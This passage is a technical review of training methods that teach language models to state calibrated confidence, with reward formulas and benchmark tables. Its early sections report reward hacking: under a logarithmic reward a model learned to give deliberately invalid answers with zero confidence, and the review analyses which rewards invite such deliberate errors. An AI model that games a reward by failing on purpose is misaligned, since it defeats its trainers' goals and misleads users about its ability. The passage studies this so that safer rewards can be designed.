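At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model gets a higher reward for that than for trying to answer correctly.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also output an invalid answer. Under the logarithmic reward, it learned to give the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right. Under RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic reward did not cause this behavior on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with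 62.1% for RLCR.

### When a reward invites deliberate errors

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A deliberate error never pays if two conditions hold:

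f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1

f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0

Under the first condition, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability as its confidence. The second ensures that a better answer earns at least as much expected reward as a worse one. An honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Under the first condition, this difference never decreases as p increases, so if it is nonnegative near p = 0, it is nonnegative for every p.

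If RLCR's reward multiplied the squared error by a weight k, a right answer given with near-zero confidence would earn about 1 − k and a wrong one about 0. A weight above 1 would therefore reward the wrong answer more, so RLCR's weight of 1 is already the largest safe one. With k = 2, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%. Under the logarithmic reward, honest reporting breaks even at a 65% chance of being right.

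Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, the accuracies were:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR (k = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared error counted twice (k = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Counting the squared error twice eliminated 16% of the right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This fits the theory, since giving up increases the reward only when the chance of success is low.

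However, the incentive doesn't fully determine how training turns out. On one set of mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another, doubling the weight did almost no harm, even on problems that the model got right less than a third of the time. A safe reward removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, but it doesn't ensure that training goes well. One that satisfied both conditions but punished overconfidence more than underconfidence reduced accuracy on the first set by 13 to 20 percentage points.

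### Results inside and outside the training task

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA with all the evidence and on six other datasets covering facts, science, common sense and mathematics.

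| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

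Ordinary RLVR raised the ECE only on the other sets, from 0.40 to 0.46. Accuracy there hardly changed, so the increase must reflect higher confidence. The pattern was the same with training on mathematics, where RLVR lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.39 to 0.26 but raised it elsewhere from 0.45 to 0.49. RLCR lowered it to 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere.

The classifier in the table is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right. It did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA and was better at ranking answers in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. But it takes as much compute to run as the RLVR model, and its advantage in mathematics disappeared on other kinds of question.

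Most of RLCR's benefit comes from the reward, not the written analysis. When told to skip the analysis, the RLCR model wrote fewer than half as many tokens, and its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The average ECE of 0.21 on the other sets includes large errors in both directions. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model was right 12.1% of the time with an ECE of 0.34, so its average confidence was at most 46%. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91.3% of the time with an ECE of 0.30, so its average confidence was at least 61%. If the averages were close to these limits, confidence was only about 15 points higher on CommonsenseQA, while accuracy was 79 points higher. Part of the gain outside the training task therefore seems to come from giving moderate confidences where the RLVR model gave near-certain ones.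 On CommonsenseQA, the RLVR model had the better ECE, 0.09, because its near-certain confidence was close to its accuracy. RLCR still ranked answers better on both sets.

### Confidence across rollouts

When a model answers the same question several times, its confidences should also be consistent with each other. At most one of several different answers can be right, so the confidences in them should total no more than 1. If a model gives three different answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the total is 2.4. Damani and colleagues averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 1. On other datasets they often exceeded 1, but by far less than the RLVR model's totals did.

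In another test, the model wrote several analyses of the same fixed answer. Its confidence usually varied little between analyses, so averaging the values improved the Brier score only modestly. Neither test shows that RLCR makes the model give the same answer more often.

Coherent confidences can improve a vote among rollouts. If two rollouts answer A with a confidence of 0.3 each and one answers B with 0.9, a weighted vote chooses B by 0.9 to 0.6. Across seven question sets, weighting votes by stated confidence was more accurate than a majority vote or taking the single most confident answer. Althoubi found no significant gain from weighting, but didn't use models trained to state accurate confidence.

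### Does accurate confidence cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration pull training in opposite directions. Their argument assumes that a model is overconfident and that its more confident rollouts are more often right. Making right rollouts more common then also makes confident rollouts more common, which raises average confidence when calibration requires lowering it. Conversely, making confident rollouts rarer removes more right answers than wrong ones. In their formula, the inner product of the two gradients (a measure of how far the two directions of change agree) is

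−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ)

where ℓ is the calibration loss, c is average confidence, R is whether a rollout is right and φ is its confidence. When the model is overconfident, ∂ℓ/∂c is positive. Since the covariance is also positive by assumption, the product is negative.

The mathematics is correct for the quantity being calculated, but that quantity treats the model's accuracy as fixed. Suppose half of a model's rollouts are right, with an average confidence of 0.95 for right ones and 0.85 for wrong ones. Average confidence is then 0.90, which is 40 points above accuracy. If training makes 60% of the rollouts right without changing those two averages, overall average confidence rises to 0.91, but the gap shrinks to 31 points. Each point of accuracy gained this way raises average confidence by at most one point, so it can't widen the gap.

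The argument also assumes that confidence is fixed for each rollout. But a model that writes its confidence after its answer can change the confidence without changing the answer, so the conflict is avoidable. It could still arise in training because RLCR applies one reward to the whole response. A rollout with sound reasoning and a badly chosen confidence can lose credit for the reasoning too.

RLCR's formula suggests another possible cost. A right answer earns 2q more than a wrong answer stated with the same confidence. At q = 0.9 the difference is 1.8, but at q = 0.1 it is only 0.2, compared with 1 under ordinary RLVR whatever the confidence. As the model learns to express doubt about hard questions, it also gets a weaker signal about how to answer them. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation offsets some of this, though it can introduce the bias towards overconfidence described earlier.)

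Ma and colleagues' solution, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), gives the reasoning and answer tokens the ordinary correctness reward and separately rewards the confidence tokens for closeness to a target. The target is a weighted average of the rollout's own outcome and the share of right answers in its group. If 6 of 8 rollouts are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.875 for a right rollout and 0.375 for a wrong one.

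DCPO measures closeness by absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out. In the example, a model that couldn't tell its right rollouts from its wrong ones should state a confidence of 0.75. But its average absolute error would be 0.19 at 0.75 and 0.125 at 0.875, so it earns a higher reward by stating 0.875.

On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128 after DCPO, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 after RLCR. After GRPO alone, its accuracy was 60.4%, but only 57.4% when the prompt also asked for a confidence. Most of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from asking for a confidence, not from the reward. With that prompt, RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on three of the five sets and less accurate on the two AIME sets, which are the hardest and have only 30 problems each.

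Three projects from autumn 2026 have since rerun RLCR, including *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). The table compares the accuracy of RLCR with that of ordinary RLVR on the type of task used in training.

| Source | Model and task | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% |
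| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming | 51.4% | 48.2% |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-8B, programming | 58.1% | 55.3% |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
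| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |

RLCR was less accurate in nine of the ten comparisons, typically by about two points. Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but RLCR probably does reduce accuracy slightly. The effect evidently depends on the starting model and the details of training, since it ranges from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 7.

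*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* also found DCPO more accurate than RLCR, with a score of 72.2% in mathematics, but did not reproduce its advantage in calibration. DCPO's ECE was 0.217, compared with 0.159 for RLCR.

Damani and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy in a variant of their method. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, they trained the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put a seemingly random number in the answer field. Accuracy rose to 49.8% when they added a sentence to the prompt warning the model not to do this on questions unrelated to mathematics. Most of the loss therefore came from final answers that didn't match the reasoning, not from lost knowledge.

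### Starting from a wider range of confidences

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already produces at least occasionally. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. The paper shows that the push towards a particular confidence value is

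π × (u − J)

where π is the probability that the model states that value, u is the expected reward for it and J is the model's current average reward.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but states 0.9 in 99% of rollouts and 0.3 in the rest. The push towards 0.3 is about 0.004. If the model already stated 0.3 half the time, the push would be 0.09, or 25 times as strong. This may be why Qwen3-8B's confidence barely changed with difficulty after RLCR training. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

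The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between its own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not) and the success rate on that question. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the target is 0.8 for the correct responses and 0.3 for the incorrect ones, which averages to the success rate of 0.6. The training data contain equal numbers of responses for each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence from every response but the reasoning only from correct ones, so that it doesn't imitate mistakes.

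Adding the supervised CalibSFT stage to RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. Accuracy rose by about two points on both. CalibSFT also improved calibration and discrimination when added to the four other training methods tested, including DCPO. A model trained with CalibSFT alone had an AUROC of 0.61 on general questions, lower than the untrained model's 0.66. Apparently the supervised stage made the model able to state low confidence, and reinforcement learning taught it when to do so.

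### Reading the confidence instead of having the model write it

A wide range of confidences is of little use if right and wrong answers share the same values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* measured how many values a model effectively uses by

1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of each value)

A model that states a confidence of 0.95 in 50% of its answers, 0.9 in 30% and 0.5 in 20% has an effective number of distinct confidence values of 2.6. Models trained with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO all had effective numbers below 10.

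Some of the information missing from the GRPO model's written confidence was still in its token probabilities. When a model writes "0.9", it also assigns probabilities to the other digits it could have written. Averaging the possible values, weighted by those probabilities, instead of using the written number raised the model's AUROC in mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 without further training. The ECE hardly changed, so the average ranked answers better but was about as poorly calibrated as the written number.

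The paper's own method, CREDO, sets aside two special tokens that stand for high and low confidence. After the answer and a short analysis, the software reads their probabilities and calculates

confidence = P(high) ÷ (P(high) + P(low))

If the two probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, the confidence is 0.75. Because this number is calculated from the model's output probabilities, training can adjust it by ordinary regression towards a target like DCPO's, without waiting for the model to write a better number. The idea resembles Yaldiz and colleagues' separate loss for the answer token, but it leaves the answer token alone.

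CREDO also changes how the model learns to answer, by giving more weight to rollouts whose outcome differs most from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes. In a single training run, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy in mathematics, with an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.93. Accuracy was 72.1% without the extra weighting, so the new way of reading confidence doesn't explain the whole gain in accuracy.

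CREDO gives operators finer control over which answers to accept. In mathematics, an operator could choose among 372 distinct confidence thresholds with CREDO but only 15 with RLCR. When each model kept only the more confident half of its mathematics answers, CREDO was right 98.6% of the time and RLCR 95.2%. In programming, the figures were 88.5% and 80.9%. CREDO's lead partly reflects its higher overall accuracy. The method also requires access to token probabilities, so users of a closed model could benefit only if its developer reported the confidence score to them.

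### Adding confidence in the reasoning

A model that notices a weak step in its argument may still state high confidence in the answer. Lee and Lee therefore have the model state two confidences, one in its reasoning (r) and one in its answer (q). Their method, RL-ARC, starts from RLCR's reward and subtracts a further penalty:

right answer: λ₁(q − r)²

wrong answer: λ₂r²

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. On general questions, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.16 with RL-ARC, compared with 0.20 with RLCR, and Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.17, compared with 0.22. RL-ARC also recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost in mathematics, including over half of the 7-point loss on the distilled Llama model.

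It's less clear that the model learned to judge its reasoning. Nothing in the reward checks the reasoning, so a flawed argument that reaches the right answer is treated like a sound one. The extra penalty also shifts the best confidence downwards. If both constants equal λ, the expected reward is highest at

q = p ÷ (1 + λp(1 − p))

With λ = 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of about 63%. Models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so lowering their stated confidence across the board would reduce the ECE there even if they had learned nothing about which answers to doubt.

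The results for Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with a shift toward lower confidence, because its AUROC on general questions was 0.54 with both methods. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for right answers, the ECE was 0.21, no better than RLCR's, but when they kept only the penalty for wrong answers, it was 0.15. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69, so lower confidence doesn't fully explain that model's results.

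### Training a model to abstain at a chosen risk

A developer can also train the model to decline when its chance of being right is below a threshold t. Wu and colleagues turned the test scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which an error costs t/(1 − t) points, into a training reward. They averaged it over many thresholds, with a weight w(t) that reflects how much each level of risk matters. Tan and colleagues give the resulting rewards for a stated confidence c:

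right answer: the integral of w(t) from 0 to c

wrong answer: minus the integral of w(t) × t/(1 − t) from 0 to c

Any non-negative weighting for which the first integral is finite satisfies the conditions against deliberate errors. If w(t) = 2(1 − t), the two integrals are 2c − c² and −c², which match RLCR's reward exactly. RLCR is therefore equivalent to training a model to abstain correctly at every threshold at once, with more weight on low thresholds. After training, a user can choose a threshold based on how much risk is acceptable and ignore any answer whose confidence is below it.

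A model learns less when it is trained at only one threshold. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error, so answering is worthwhile only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. On HotpotQA, this model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.31, only slightly better than ordinary RLVR's 0.37. But the researchers told the model not to abstain during this test, so the result is weak evidence of how well it had learned to abstain.

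In Lee and Lee's comparison, a version of Wu and colleagues' method that combined confidences stated throughout the reasoning did about as well as RLCR in mathematics. On general questions with Qwen3-8B, it did worse, with an ECE of 0.31 against RLCR's 0.22.

### New domains and larger models

The improvement over ordinary RLVR carries over to new subjects, though calibration there is still much worse than on the training task. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics had an ECE on general questions of 0.52 after RLVR, 0.31 after RLCR and 0.18 after RLCR with CalibSFT. Accuracy was 44 to 46% in all three cases, so most of the difference comes from the confidence. The improvement also seems to transfer between programming and mathematics. A CREDO model trained only on programming had an ECE of 0.117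 in mathematics, compared with 0.170 for RLCR and 0.335 for GRPO.

There is much less evidence about model size. These comparisons used models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. RLCR improved calibration in every model family tested, but the benefit varied. On HotpotQA, it lowered the ECE of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 to 0.09 but that of Qwen3-8B only to 0.23. CREDO's lead in calibration grew as model size increased from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but that range is narrow. Ye and colleagues trained a 106-billion-parameter forecaster with a Brier reward, so training on a scoring rule is feasible at that size. But their reward scored only the probabilities of future events, so the result doesn't show whether a model that large can learn to judge its own answers without becoming less accurate.
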